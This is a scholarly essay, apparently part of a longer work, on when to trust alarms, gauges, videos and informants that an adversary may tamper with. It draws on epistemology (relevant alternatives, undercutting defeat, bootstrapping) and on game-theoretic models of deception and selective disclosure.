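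Dretske answered that the visitor knows the animals are zebras but doesn't know that they aren't painted mules. This means giving up closure, the principle that someone who knows a thing also knows whatever he can see follows from it. Dretske replaced closure with the idea of relevant alternatives. The visitor has to be able to rule out antelopes and horses, but he need not rule out painted mules unless something makes them a real possibility.

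Goldman (1976) built an account of knowledge on the same idea, that to know something is to be able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. In his best-known case, Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a real barn, but somebody has filled the district with papier-mâché fronts that look just like barns from the road. Most readers agree that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn, because he was lucky to look at a real one. The fakes are relevant alternatives because they are nearby, even though Henry has never heard of them.

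Dretske later applied this approach to instruments. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines what it takes for a signal r to carry the information that s is F, where k stands for what the receiver already knows:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

For Dretske, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if the probability of fuel, given the reading, is exactly 1. One reason is that a high probability is not enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, it is very probably red, but we do not know that it is. Another reason is that a lower threshold would allow information to be lost in transmission. With a chain of two links, each 91% reliable, the probability at the far end could fall to about 83%, even though each link met the threshold on its own.

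By this standard the vault's alarm never carries the information that the night was quiet, since even an untouched alarm leaves a 0.05% chance of a break-in. Dretske avoided results like this with what he called channel conditions. A voltmeter's needle depends on the voltage, but also on the resistance of the wires and the stiffness of a spring. As long as the wires and the spring do not in fact vary, he counted them as part of the channel rather than as something the needle indicates. The needle then carries information about the voltage, even for someone who has never tested the spring.

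The definition also explains why a gauge that informs us about the tank does not inform us about itself. If nobody can in fact rig the gauge, "no one has rigged it" already has a probability of 1 before anyone looks, so the second half of the definition is not met. Jaeger (2004) objected that Dretske's account of information conflicts with his denial of closure, but this feature of the definition seems to reconcile them.

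While nobody can reach the wire between the vault's sensor and the panel, whether the lamp stays unlit depends only on the vault. Once Bruno can reach the wire, the lamp also depends on the wire, because tampering turns a channel condition into a variable. The same model of alarm may therefore carry information in one town and not in another, and the manager may be unable to tell which kind of town she is in.

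Dretske also described an attendant who reads the pressure in a boiler from an excellent gauge. A nervous engineer adds a warning light in case the gauge fails, and the light comes on by mistake. The gauge still carries its information, but staff who see the light will stop believing it. An adversary could deliberately discredit a sound detector in the same way, without touching it. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, criticized the boiler example because measurements of continuous quantities such as pressure always come with some error. He thought the lack of a serious treatment of such measurements was one of the worst flaws in Dretske's book. His criticism also applies here, because a manager deciding whether to call the police needs a number between 0 and 1, which an account that deals only in certainty can't provide.

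### When tampering becomes a relevant possibility

Dretske and Goldman largely left the choice of relevant alternatives to judgment. An example from *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, *George Washington Law Review*, 2026) helps to separate the grounds for suspicion. Two cars collide at an intersection. A bystander filming her dog catches the crash in the background, and her video shows that the plaintiff's light was green. She testifies that the video is as she shot it and hands over her phone for inspection.

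Software could have generated the whole scene from a line of text. Diamantis and colleagues think this possibility alone is no reason to exclude the video, because a stranger to the dispute has no reason to fake one and then lie under oath. American courts have mostly agreed. In 2020 an Illinois appeals court rejected the argument that every recording is now suspect because manipulation is easy, since nobody had offered any evidence of tampering in the case.

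If the bystander is instead the plaintiff's sister, she has a motive, and a court would want to know more. She is still a fairly good witness if she cannot edit video and never let go of her phone. If the bystander is a stranger but the plaintiff's brother repaired her phone the week after the crash, someone with a motive had access to it, and the video needs support from other evidence even if it looks perfect. If the shadows in the video fall the wrong way for the time of day, that specific sign would justify doubt even if nobody could say who had tampered or why.

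Known motive combined with known access should be enough to end default trust in a detector. Waiting for specific signs of tampering is a mistake, because a competent adversary removes them. Trusting a detector until something looks wrong works well against Derek, the clumsy thief, but badly against Bruno. Neither motive nor access is enough alone, because nearly everyone would like the contents of a bank vault and every cleaner has access.

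Many philosophers also hold that a belief needs more evidence when more depends on it. A forecast good enough for mowing the lawn may not be good enough for going sailing. The airport thermometer in Paris was good enough for travelers choosing a coat, but on the same day it may not have been good enough to settle a bet.

### A reason to stop relying on the evidence

Suppose the manager learns that Bruno had the panel open yesterday. John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can count against a belief. If a wall looks red to someone and a friend with a better view tells her it is white, she has a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite. If she learns instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, she has an undercutting defeater. Both white and red walls look red under red light, so she loses her reason for thinking the wall is red but gains no reason to think it is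 white.

News that somebody controls the alarm is almost purely undercutting. It weakens silence as evidence that there is no burglary, but gives almost no reason to believe that there is one. If every burglar could suppress a vault's alarm, silence would barely change the manager's estimate of the chance of a burglary. Earl Warren treated an undercutting defeater as a rebutting one when he took a reason, of sorts, to give the absence of sabotage in California less weight as a reason to believe that saboteurs were there.

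Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that the standard rules for revising probabilities cannot represent undercutting properly. An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. A wall is equally likely to be red or white, and there is a 10% chance that a red lamp is on, whichever color the wall is. The wall looks red if the lamp is on and looks its true color if the lamp is off. The probability that the wall looks red is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55, and the probability that it is red and looks red is 0.50. Someone who sees it look red should therefore be 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%, sure that it is red.

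If she records "the wall is red, 91%" and then discovers that the lamp is on, the standard rule leaves her at 91%. She began by treating the lamp and the wall's color as independent, and an update on the color alone keeps them independent, so learning about the lamp cannot change her confidence in the color. If she instead records "the wall looks red", discovering that the lamp is on correctly returns her to 50%.

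Weisberg took the problem as a reason to reject the rules, because they are incompatible with the view that any belief drawn from experience can be undercut, even the belief that the wall looks red. On that view, recording appearances only moves the problem to beliefs about appearances. Miller replies that a person learning from experience needs more than a rule for updating. The person must also decide what the experience should make her believe, and that step can link the wall to the lamp. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, accepts Weisberg's criticism and proposes a new rule, under which what a person should learn from an experience depends on her background theory.

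None of this should trouble the manager much, since she can nearly always tell whether a lamp is lit. But she should write "panel silent" in her log, not "no break-in", so that if she later learns that Bruno tampered with the panel in March, she can discount that month's entries.

Someone who relies on a detector also has to remember where her beliefs came from. In *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, Sturgeon argues that the orthodox account of undercutting is mistaken, and that an undercutting defeater works only together with a belief about what one's other beliefs rest on. Suppose she thinks she has the watchman's own word that all is well, when he was only reading the panel aloud. If she then learns that the panel was rigged, she will see no reason to change her mind.

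### The gauge that confirms itself

Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver called Roxanne shows what can go wrong if the manager tries to establish that a detector is sound by using it. Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge works, although it does. One day she sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From the reading and that conclusion, she infers that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same on many other days, notes that the gauge has been right every time, and infers that it is reliable.

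Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. Yet each step of her reasoning seems justified under reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her eyes and the gauge are both reliable, so her beliefs about the reading and the tank are justified, and she infers the rest by ordinary logic. Stewart Cohen concluded that the same problem arises for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think it reliable. He called the result "easy knowledge". On such a theory, someone who sees a red table could conclude that it is red, and therefore that it is not a white table under red lights, without looking at the lights.

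Probability theory shows that Roxanne's mistake was to treat each match between the gauge and the tank as something she had observed. Suppose the tank is equally likely to be at any of four levels, because her brother drives the car and refills it unpredictably. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the gauge is perfect and a 50% chance that it shows levels at random. Any given reading, such as "full", is equally likely from a perfect gauge and a random one, so it doesn't change the 50% probability that the gauge is perfect. After 100 readings that probability is still 50%, and so is the probability that all 100 readings were right.

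A dipstick lets her test the gauge. A perfect gauge would always match the dipstick and a random one would match it one time in four, so a single match raises the probability that the gauge is perfect to 80%, and three matches raise it to 98.5%. This assumes that anyone who might have rigged the gauge cannot tell when she is about to use the dipstick.

Philosophers want a diagnosis that does not depend on choosing probabilities. One suggestion is that Roxanne's reasoning is circular. Titelbaum points out that some circular reasoning seems harmless, since we trust our senses partly because of what we have learned through them before. He suggests instead that she has set up an investigation she cannot lose. She starts with no justification for thinking the gauge reliable, and she knows that her readings will never justify her in thinking it unreliable. If reliabilism is true, she also knows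 that if the gauge is reliable, her readings will justify her in thinking so.

Titelbaum compares the case to that of a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is really a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he does not. The jester is in fact a ladies' man, and all his stories are true. But the king has no more reason to believe this than he had before, because he would have heard much the same stories either way. The bank's 59 successful tests are likewise no evidence about tampering, because the results would have been much the same with or without it.

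Juan Comesaña and Carolina Sartorio attribute the fault to evidence that makes no difference to the conclusion. Wielenberg objects that this diagnosis fits their color-vision case but fails for a version of Roxanne's. Weisberg would reject all reasoning of this type. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, find a blanket rejection unwarranted and think fairly modest restrictions are enough.

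Of these, Titelbaum's diagnosis is the most useful against an adversary, because the manager can apply it before she runs a test by asking whether the result could have counted against the detector if somebody were controlling it. The remedies he lists for theories of knowledge are less helpful to her. One is to hold that people who lack justification can always tell that they lack it, but Bruno is paid to prevent that. Another is to deny closure, which would let Roxanne know that her tank is full without knowing that her gauge is right.

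Wright offers the simplest remedy, which is to require prior evidence that a gauge is reliable but not that perception is. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory strict enough to rule out Roxanne's reasoning will end in skepticism. That is a serious threat for our senses, because we can check them only against one another, whereas we can check a fuel gauge by putting a stick in the tank.

### The deceived manager

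Suppose two managers have the same training, the same make of alarm and the same reassuring reports from the police. Both see a silent panel and conclude that the night was quiet. The first manager is right, but Bruno controls the second manager's panel, and her vault is empty. Is her belief any less justified than her colleague's?

This is an everyday version of the new evil demon problem, which Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised against reliabilism in the early 1980s. They imagined a person whose experiences match ours exactly but come from a demon trying to deceive him. His ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, but he responds to his experiences as sensibly as we do, so it seems wrong to call his beliefs unjustified if ours are justified. If that is right, justification does not require reliability. Some philosophers reply that the victim has only an excuse for his beliefs, like someone who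 breaks a promise because he was locked in a room.

Either way, the vault can be robbed even if the manager acted reasonably. After a robbery, whether she was at fault is a separate question from whether the alarm can be relied on, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. When the head of the bank in Gelsenkirchen said that his branch had met recognized technical standards, he was answering the question about fault.

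The first manager may have done no more than the second to justify trusting her alarm. If Bruno was equally able to reach both panels and happened to choose the other bank, the first manager is in the same position as Henry when he looks at the one real barn.

### "I would have heard"

Default trust in an instrument depends on having no reason to doubt it. The manager trusts the panel partly because nobody has told her that anything is wrong with it. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has studied when such silence supports a belief, beginning with his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

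In the Illinois Times, Goldberg recalls telling a friend that extreme global poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend denied it, saying he would have heard. The same reasoning would be sound if someone claimed that the Eiffel Tower had collapsed, because we would know if it had. But the fall in poverty had received little coverage, so the friend would probably not have heard about it even though it was true.

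According to Goldberg, the inference assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that reporters are competent and can get their findings published, and that the reports reach us in the ordinary course of the day. These assumptions hold for the Eiffel Tower but often fail for conditions in a local prison, which few people can see and which fewer newspapers cover than before. Someone who hears nothing about the prison will go on believing whatever he believed already.

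*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013) concludes that when someone lacks good enough evidence to justify believing a claim, that lack is itself good enough evidence to justify believing the claim is false. The paper makes coverage a necessary condition. Without it, the conclusion would be absurd, because a manager with no alarm, and so no evidence of a break-in, would be justified in believing that none had happened.

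An adversary can make any of Goldberg's assumptions fail, for example by entering through a wall with no sensor or by bribing the guard who passes on reports. A source that is competent and willing but not free to report is the most misleading, because its past performance gives the hearer good reason to think it would have reported any problem. So the manager should ask who would have told her if someone had tampered with the panel. If only the firm that maintains it would have, and that firm is also the most likely culprit, then the lack of bad news is very weak evidence that the panel is intact.

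### Fakes that nobody can detect

People have long trusted video by default, but they may soon stop. Deepfakes are recordings that software has fabricated to look or sound real. Researchers keep finding telltale flaws in them, such as unnatural blinking, and deepfake makers keep removing those flaws, often by training their software against the latest detector. Diamantis and colleagues therefore ask what would follow from "deepest fakes", which would be free to make and impossible to tell from genuine recordings by their content.

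Certifying recordings as they are made would give only limited protection. Phones can report false locations, and in 2018 researchers showed how to alter footage on police body cameras. An adversary can also point an untampered camera at a screen playing a fake. As with the hair dryer and the thermometer, the camera would accurately record what was in front of it.

Diamantis and colleagues find deepfakes harder to answer than Descartes's demon in one respect. A follower of Pryor can dismiss the demon because nobody has evidence that it exists, but we have plenty of evidence that deepfakes exist, and it undercuts the default credibility of every video. A reliabilist can't set deepfakes aside as a remote possibility either, especially in a courtroom, where both sides badly want to win. The demon is also usually supposed to supply a consistent illusion, whereas two parties to a lawsuit may produce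 flawless videos that contradict each other.

Diamantis and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that courts should stop believing videos. They compare video to testimony. Any witness can lie, and jurors who watch witnesses closely do little better than chance at telling which ones are lying. English and American courts once dealt with this by refusing to hear whole classes of people, including the parties, their spouses, convicted criminals and atheists. Legislatures began abolishing these rules in the 1840s, and courts came to rely on cross-examination and on whatever other evidence bore on the story. Diamantis and colleagues expect courts to handle video the same way. They say that if courts ever do exclude recordings as a precaution, the rule should cover only those from witnesses with a plausible motive to lie.

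In the terms of the older debate, they move video from Burge's category to Fricker's. Looking real would no longer be reason enough to believe a recording, but the person who vouches for it and the surrounding facts could still give us reason to. This is persuasive for the woman with the dog. It is less persuasive when the recording comes from one of the parties, nobody else was present, and the event left no other trace, which is true of many important recordings.

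Too much doubt is also harmful. It would lead people to reject the dog owner's video along with the forgeries. It also helps liars, who can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, as Donald Trump did in 2024 with photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. The philosopher Regina Rini fears that distrust of recordings would make testimony less reliable too, because people speak more carefully when somebody may be recording them. Diamantis and colleagues worry less about skeptical jurors, and say that if the public comes to distrust recordings, juries should too. That is reasonable if the distrust is proportionate. Suppose that a driver whose light was green would produce a video of it nine times in ten, and one whose light was red would forge such a video three times in ten. The video would still triple the odds that the light was green, so a juror who ignored it would be ignoring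 good evidence.

The "three times in ten" is invented, and philosophy cannot replace it with a real figure. Arguments like these can establish what a juror needs besides the recording before she may believe it, and which facts would take that justification away, but not how many recordings are forged. When Diamantis and colleagues searched American case law in September 2024, they found only twenty cases that mentioned deepfakes. They warn against taking comfort from this, since few judges would have thought to look. They are right by Goldberg's test, because if courts cannot recognize a good forgery, we would not have heard about it.

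## Game theory: an adversary who anticipates the observer's trust

A burglar has more reason to silence an alarm that the manager trusts than one she ignores, and a driver has less reason to forge a video that no juror would believe. How often people tamper therefore depends partly on how much others trust the alarm or video, so a figure such as "one burglar in ten" may change when that trust changes. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide, tries to work out the rate of tampering and the level of trust together.

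Game theory's main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own. In equilibrium, the manager trusts the panel as much as the burglars' behavior warrants, and the burglars have already taken her trust into account.

### How much a tamperer can take away

Suppose the manager writes down a probability of a break-in every morning and later receives a penalty equal to the square of her error. If she writes 1% and there is a break-in, the penalty is 0.99², or about 0.98 points. If there is none, the penalty is almost zero. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that she minimizes her expected penalty by writing down the probability she believes.

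Suppose a tamperer controls the panel and wants her penalty to be as high as possible. If she ignores the panel and writes 1% every morning, her expected penalty over 10,000 nights is 99 points, whatever he does to the panel. He can make the panel useless to her, but he cannot raise her expected penalty above 99 in equilibrium, because her strategy is then the best available reply to his, and ignoring the panel is one of the available replies. The argument also holds if he can reach the panel only on some nights, or if he may not exist at all.

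The obvious objection is that she may not know about him. A manager who takes a rigged panel at face value is not playing her best reply, so the argument does not protect her. The table gives the expected penalties over 10,000 nights for the vault's usual alarm:

| Share of burglars who suppress the alarm | She ignores the panel | She takes it at face value | She allows for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
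| 0% | 99 | 69 | 69 |
| 10% | 99 | 74 | 74 |
| 50% | 99 | 95 | 91 |
| 100% | 99 | 121 | 99 |

A manager who has never heard of tampering loses very little when one burglar in ten can suppress the alarm. She would do better to ignore the panel only if more than about 58% of burglars could suppress it. With a logarithmic penalty, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, the threshold is 54%.

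The guarantee covers only the observer's average, so she can still be wrong on the night of a burglary. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines deception as sending a message that leaves the hearer with less accurate beliefs than some other available message would. By that definition, a good poker player regularly deceives opponents who know that she bluffs, and only a hearer who ignores the message altogether can't be deceived.

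### The enemy who behaves like a friend

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) examines whether an observer can learn from experience if a source is honest. It describes someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who chooses when to lie.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the adversary reasons. Every week a gang tries to rob one of two warehouses, choosing each equally often. The police can guard only one, and an informer tells them which one to guard. There is a 90% chance that he is loyal to the police and a 10% chance that he works for the gang. After each attempt, everybody learns where the gang went. The goods are worth £1 million in each of the first ten weeks and £20 million in the eleventh.

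If the enemy lies in the first week, the gang gets £1 million. The police then stop listening and guard a warehouse at random, so the gang can expect half of everything that follows, or £14.5 million, for a total of £15.5 million. If he tells the truth for ten weeks and lies in the eleventh, the gang gets nothing until the eleventh week, when it gets £20 million. Lying in any of the other small weeks is worth less than lying in the first, so he tells the truth until the eleventh week.

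Either kind of informer would therefore give the police ten accurate tips, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their trust should still be 90% on the eleventh night. They should still follow his tip, because it leaves an expected loss of £2 million, compared with £10 million if they guard at random. But if someone unexpectedly offers them a second patrol for that night, they should be willing to pay up to £2 million for it. Police who wrongly assume that an enemy would name a warehouse at random will think the second patrol is worth only about £1,100. Each accurate tip doubles their odds that the informer is a friend, so after ten they will be 99.99% sure of him, and they will expect even an enemy to be wrong only half the time.

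A record of accurate tips is much better evidence of friendship if an enemy would have been tempted to break it. Suppose there are only two weeks, with goods worth £15 million in the first and £20 million in the second. An enemy who lies at once can expect £25 million for the gang, more than the £20 million from waiting, so an accurate tip in the first week proves that the informer is a friend. If the early stakes are large enough to tempt an enemy but too small to make him always lie, he may lie early some of the time, and each accurate tip is then some evidence that the informer is a friend. The abstract of Sobel's 1985 paper says that a source becomes credible by providing information that is "accurate and valuable", and the value matters as much as the accuracy. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, apply the model to spies and other political partnerships, which they expect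 to last until one partner exploits the other's trust.

One precaution is to start with small stakes and raise them gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) find in *Starting small to communicate* that this is the best arrangement when the possible conflict of interest is large, although in their model the person with the hidden motive receives the advice instead of giving it. The stakes must rise at a rate that keeps that person just tempted enough at every step to reveal the motive some of the time. A jump from £1 million to £20 million skips the steps at which an enemy might have revealed himself.

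In the warehouse example, one lie exposes the enemy for good because a friend is never wrong, but real sources make honest mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) extend Sobel's model to sources whose information is unreliable, and conclude that a manipulator can then deceive the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose the informer's information is right only 90% of the time. A friend's tip is wrong one time in ten and a lying enemy's is wrong nine times in ten, so a wrong tip cuts the police's trust from 90% to 50% instead of to zero. Similarly, if an alarm has a 5% miss rate, a burglar who controls it can pass off a deliberate miss as an ordinary one.

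The assumption that a friend always tells the truth is also doubtful. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but fears looking biased. If she cares enough about being believed later, she will avoid saying whatever a biased adviser would say, even when it is true, and in the extreme case her advice conveys nothing. An honest engineer might play down a real fault in the vault's alarm because the bank suspects engineers of inventing faults to sell repairs. The bank then loses information because of its suspicion, even though nobody is trying to deceive it. This problem affects people more than instruments, because an instrument's readings don't depend on how it expects to be judged.

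### Saving the attack for the right night

Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, finds the same structure in cracked codes, new weapons and double agents. Using one risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether the current occasion is important enough to justify the risk.

Suppose Bruno, the professional burglar, can silence the vault's alarm once, after which the bank will discover how he did it. The vault holds £1 million in nine months out of ten and £10 million in the tenth. If there is a 5% chance each month that an inspection will find the weakness first, waiting for the £10 million is worth about £6.6 million to him. He would take £1 million today only if that chance were above 47%. Frequent inspections can therefore protect the bank even when they find nothing, because they lead him to strike while the vault holds less.

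Bruno's patience also changes what a silence means. Burglars who can suppress the alarm cause 10 of the 100 break-ins in 10,000 nights. If they all wait for the full months, while ordinary burglars strike at any time, the figures separate:

| | Break-in, before looking | Break-in, after a silence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary months | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Months with a full vault | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| All months together | 1.0% | 0.15% |

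The overall figure of 0.15% is correct on average but badly wrong for the nights when the bank has the most to lose. Axelrod warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also suggests that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. That seems plausible, since the more people rely on a source, the more an adversary gains from controlling it.

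Sobel's model deals with uncertainty about whether the source is an enemy, while *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) deals with uncertainty about what a known enemy can do. A target issues orders, and a spy may or may not be able to read them. A spy who cannot read them always takes the same neutral action. A spy who can read them may take that action too, but any other action reveals that he can read them. The target can confuse such a spy by issuing orders that do not fit the real situation, but each one lowers the target's own payoff by c.

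While the target thinks the chance that a spy is listening is above c, both sides behave unpredictably. The target issues some misleading orders, and a listening spy usually holds back but occasionally acts. Each quiet round lowers the target's suspicion. Once it falls to c or below, the target becomes completely open, and a listening spy always acts. If c is a tenth of the greatest loss a spy can cause the target in one round, and the target's suspicion starts at 50%, it takes at most six quiet rounds to fall to c or below.

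The target makes no error in reasoning. Quiet is some evidence that nobody is listening, because a listener might have acted. But the same evidence brings the target to the point where a listener would gain the most by attacking. Bils and colleagues quote the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had learned to read an opponent's serve. He said that returning the serve was easier than hiding that he could read it, and that he ignored what he knew for most of a match so that he could use it on the deciding points.

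### Why a less credible report can be more useful

An adversary may also decide what a report is designed to reveal. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, give the example of a country's leader who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can invest 2, 1 or nothing, with these profits:

| Investment | Good economy | Bad economy |
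|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firm will invest 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is less than 25% sure, and 1 in between. (When two investments are equally profitable, it makes the larger one.) The leader publicly orders a report from the central bank and specifies how informative it will be. With a known probability, the bank is independent and reports as specified. Otherwise, the leader secretly chooses what the report says.

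If the bank is certain to be independent, the leader orders a vague report, which gives good news three times in four when the economy is good and one time in four when it is bad. Good news leaves the firm 75% sure the economy is good, just enough for it to invest 2, and bad news leaves it 25% sure, just enough for it to invest 1. The average investment is 3/2. The firm earns 1/4 on average, the same as if it had invested 1 without a report.

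Now suppose there is only a two-thirds chance that the bank is independent. The vague report no longer works, because the leader would always issue good news when she could, and good news would then leave the firm only 62.5% sure. So she orders a report that reveals the truth exactly. Good news now comes from an independent bank in a good economy or from the leader in any economy, and the firm's confidence after hearing it is

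(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

That is again just enough. The firm invests 2 after good news, which it hears two thirds of the time, and nothing after bad news. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's profit rises to 1/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this "productive mistrust". The firm will believe the bank's good news only if the leader also lets the bank release news that hurts her.

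If the chance of independence falls slightly below two thirds, even an exact report cannot make the firm 75% sure, so it invests 1 whatever it hears. Its profit returns to 1/4, and average investment drops abruptly from 4/3 to 1. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a collapse must occur, for some prior and some level of credibility, whenever the leader's interests conflict with full honesty, although it rarely happens at full credibility.

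The firm benefits from its distrust only because the leader announces the design of the report beforehand and adjusts it to the firm's doubts. An alarm company that publishes its test procedure is in a similar position. But there is no reason to expect a burglar who secretly cuts a wire to reveal more because the manager trusts him less.

### What silence means when the evidence is real

Some sources can withhold a report but cannot fake one. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that withholding may then conceal nothing. Suppose an independent laboratory gives every alarm a score from 1 to 5, with all five equally common, and makers may hide their certificates but not alter them. If buyers assumed that an alarm without a certificate had an average score of 3, makers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The hidden scores would then average 2, so makers with a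 3 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 1.5, so makers with a 2 would also show theirs. Only the 1s would remain hidden, and buyers would correctly infer that an alarm without a certificate had scored 1.

This result depends on buyers knowing that every maker has a certificate and that showing it costs nothing. Buyers must also know which scores a maker would want to hide and infer that a missing certificate means a low score, which people in laboratory experiments do not always do. In 1985, the economist Ronald Dye studied what happens when the audience does not know whether the evidence exists. If half of all alarms have never been tested, makers whose alarms scored 1 or 2 can withhold their certificates and let buyers think the alarms may be untested. An alarm without a certificate then has an expected score of 2.57, so a maker with a 3 still gains by showing its certificate,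 but one with a 2 does not. A manager who asks for an alarm's maintenance log can treat a refusal as strong evidence of a bad record if the law requires a log with numbered pages. A refusal means much less if many honest firms keep no log.

A source may also run extra tests in secret and publish the ones it likes. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives the example of drug companies. The law requires them to report the results of all their trials, but only 41% of the trials due to report to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year. In the paper's model, a sender publishes one test and may then run others privately. For example, if the audience knows that the sender can run at most three more, the sender can run three uninformative tests and publish them all to prove that it is hiding none. Secret tests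 damage the sender's credibility only when the audience does not know how many there could have been.

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, consider a sender who chooses all the tests in private and shows only the results she wants to. They prove that she can do as well as if she had committed in advance to a single public test, provided that two conditions hold. She must always be able to run at least one test, and the audience must have some response that she would like no better than any of its responses to the public test.

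In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer will adopt it only if she is at least 75% sure it is good. The seller can run two tests on average, with a 50% chance after each of being able to run another. He picks a test that a good product always passes and a bad product passes 20% of the time, repeats it as often as he can, and shows the buyer one pass if he gets any. If he had run the test only once, a pass would multiply the odds that the product is good by 5 and leave the buyer 83% sure. But with repeated tests, a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so a buyer who understands the seller's method multiplies the odds by only 3 and is 75% sure. She adopts the product and gains nothing on average, the same as if she had ignored the test.

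The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Arieli and Stewart's main result uses a looser definition of equilibrium, which lets the audience form almost any belief after an unexpected disclosure. Under stricter definitions, the result holds in the product example but not always elsewhere. Dai and colleagues show that it can fail if the best public test sometimes leaves the audience with an intermediate belief that further good news would improve. The central bank's vague report does this, since bad news leaves the firm 25% sure that the economy is good and still investing 1. A leader who could run a second, secret study would publish it whenever it showed that the economy was good, so the firm would become suspicious if it saw no second study.

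### Observers who can sometimes catch a lie

*Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) models an observer who has a lie detector. The deceiver defends a computer network and can disguise honeypots (decoy machines that trap intruders) as normal systems, or normal systems as honeypots. The observer is an attacker who sees what a system appears to be and also runs a test, such as timing certain instructions, that flags some disguises as suspicious.

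The test always helps the attacker. If one kind of machine is fairly common in the network, the test forces the defender to present that kind truthfully and disguise only the rarer kind. If the two kinds are more evenly mixed, the attacker takes a machine for what it appears to be if it passes the test and for the opposite if it fails. No fixed pair of strategies is stable in this case, because one side or the other can always do better by changing its strategy. More surprisingly, the test sometimes helps the defender too, probably in part because the risk of detection makes her honest signals more believable.

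*Lies and consequences* reaches a similar conclusion for two parties whose interests partly agree. Even a small chance of detecting a lie can make complete honesty an equilibrium, as long as both sides know that chance. But these models assume that the deceiver cannot change the lie detector's error rates, so they take an independent check for granted.

### Ignoring, dismissing and randomizing

In practice, people who suspect that someone cleverer is feeding them information tend to ignore the source, get rid of everyone they suspect, or make themselves hard to predict. Each response can look irrational to an outsider, but each is sometimes right.

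Ignoring a source is the simplest response and needs no theory of the adversary. American courts do something similar when they exclude relevant evidence because it might mislead the jury. In the vault example, with one burglar in ten able to suppress the alarm, ignoring the panel would raise the manager's penalty from 74 points to 99, because she would discard about 85 genuine alarms to avoid 10 false silences. Ignoring it makes sense if she cannot estimate the tampering even roughly, or if she expects the adversary to outguess any correction she makes.

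Dismissing suspects addresses the cause, but it requires a good way of identifying who is disloyal. Suppose 10 of a bank's 200 employees work for burglars, and a loyalty test flags 90% of the disloyal employees and 10% of the loyal ones. The bank would dismiss 9 disloyal employees and 19 loyal ones. The one disloyal employee left would probably be the most skillful, and the remaining staff would be afraid to report anything odd. An adversary can also exploit the process by casting suspicion on the guard who is hardest to bribe.

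Unpredictability works well for inspections. Bruno cheats only when he expects to come out ahead, so the manager must ensure that cheating would lose him more on average than it gains. If he would gain £1 million by getting away with it and regards prison as a loss of £4 million, she must open the vault on more than one night in five. She has to let dice or a computer choose the nights, because people who try to choose at random follow habits that a patient observer can learn. Randomness also has drawbacks, since staff cannot plan around it and allies find an unpredictable partner hard to rely on.

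### Distrust with limits

Many sources are dishonest only within limits. A partisan newspaper may choose its stories and slant its headlines but never invent a train crash, because readers could check and the embarrassment would be too great. A reader who knows what a source would never falsify can rely on it for those facts and discount the rest, an attitude some writers call bounded distrust.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this idea mathematically. Each further step away from the truth costs the liar more than the last. Suppose an alarm company gains g for every percentage point it adds to its claimed hit rate, and an exaggeration of x points costs it kx² in legal risk and lost reputation. It will exaggerate until another point costs as much as it brings in, at x = g / 2k. If that comes to 5 points, an alarm with a true hit rate of 90% will be advertised at 95%, and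 a manager who knows this can subtract 5 to get the true rate. Sobel's 2019 paper makes the more general point that lies need not block information if the hearer fully expects them. Subtracting 5 fails at the top of the scale, where every alarm with a true hit rate of 95% or more is advertised at 100%, so the manager can't tell them apart.

A source can stay within its limits and still mislead. A salesman who will not lie about a test may still mention only the tests that went well. This is a problem of disclosure, where the reader can ask what the source would have shown if the news had been better. A more serious objection is that a source may break its limits when it has enough to gain. A newspaper that has never invented a story has mostly had no opportunity to do so that was worth the risk, and Sobel's enemy also never lies until the eleventh week. Bounded distrust is safest where breaking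 the limit would bring a quick and certain penalty, whatever the stakes.

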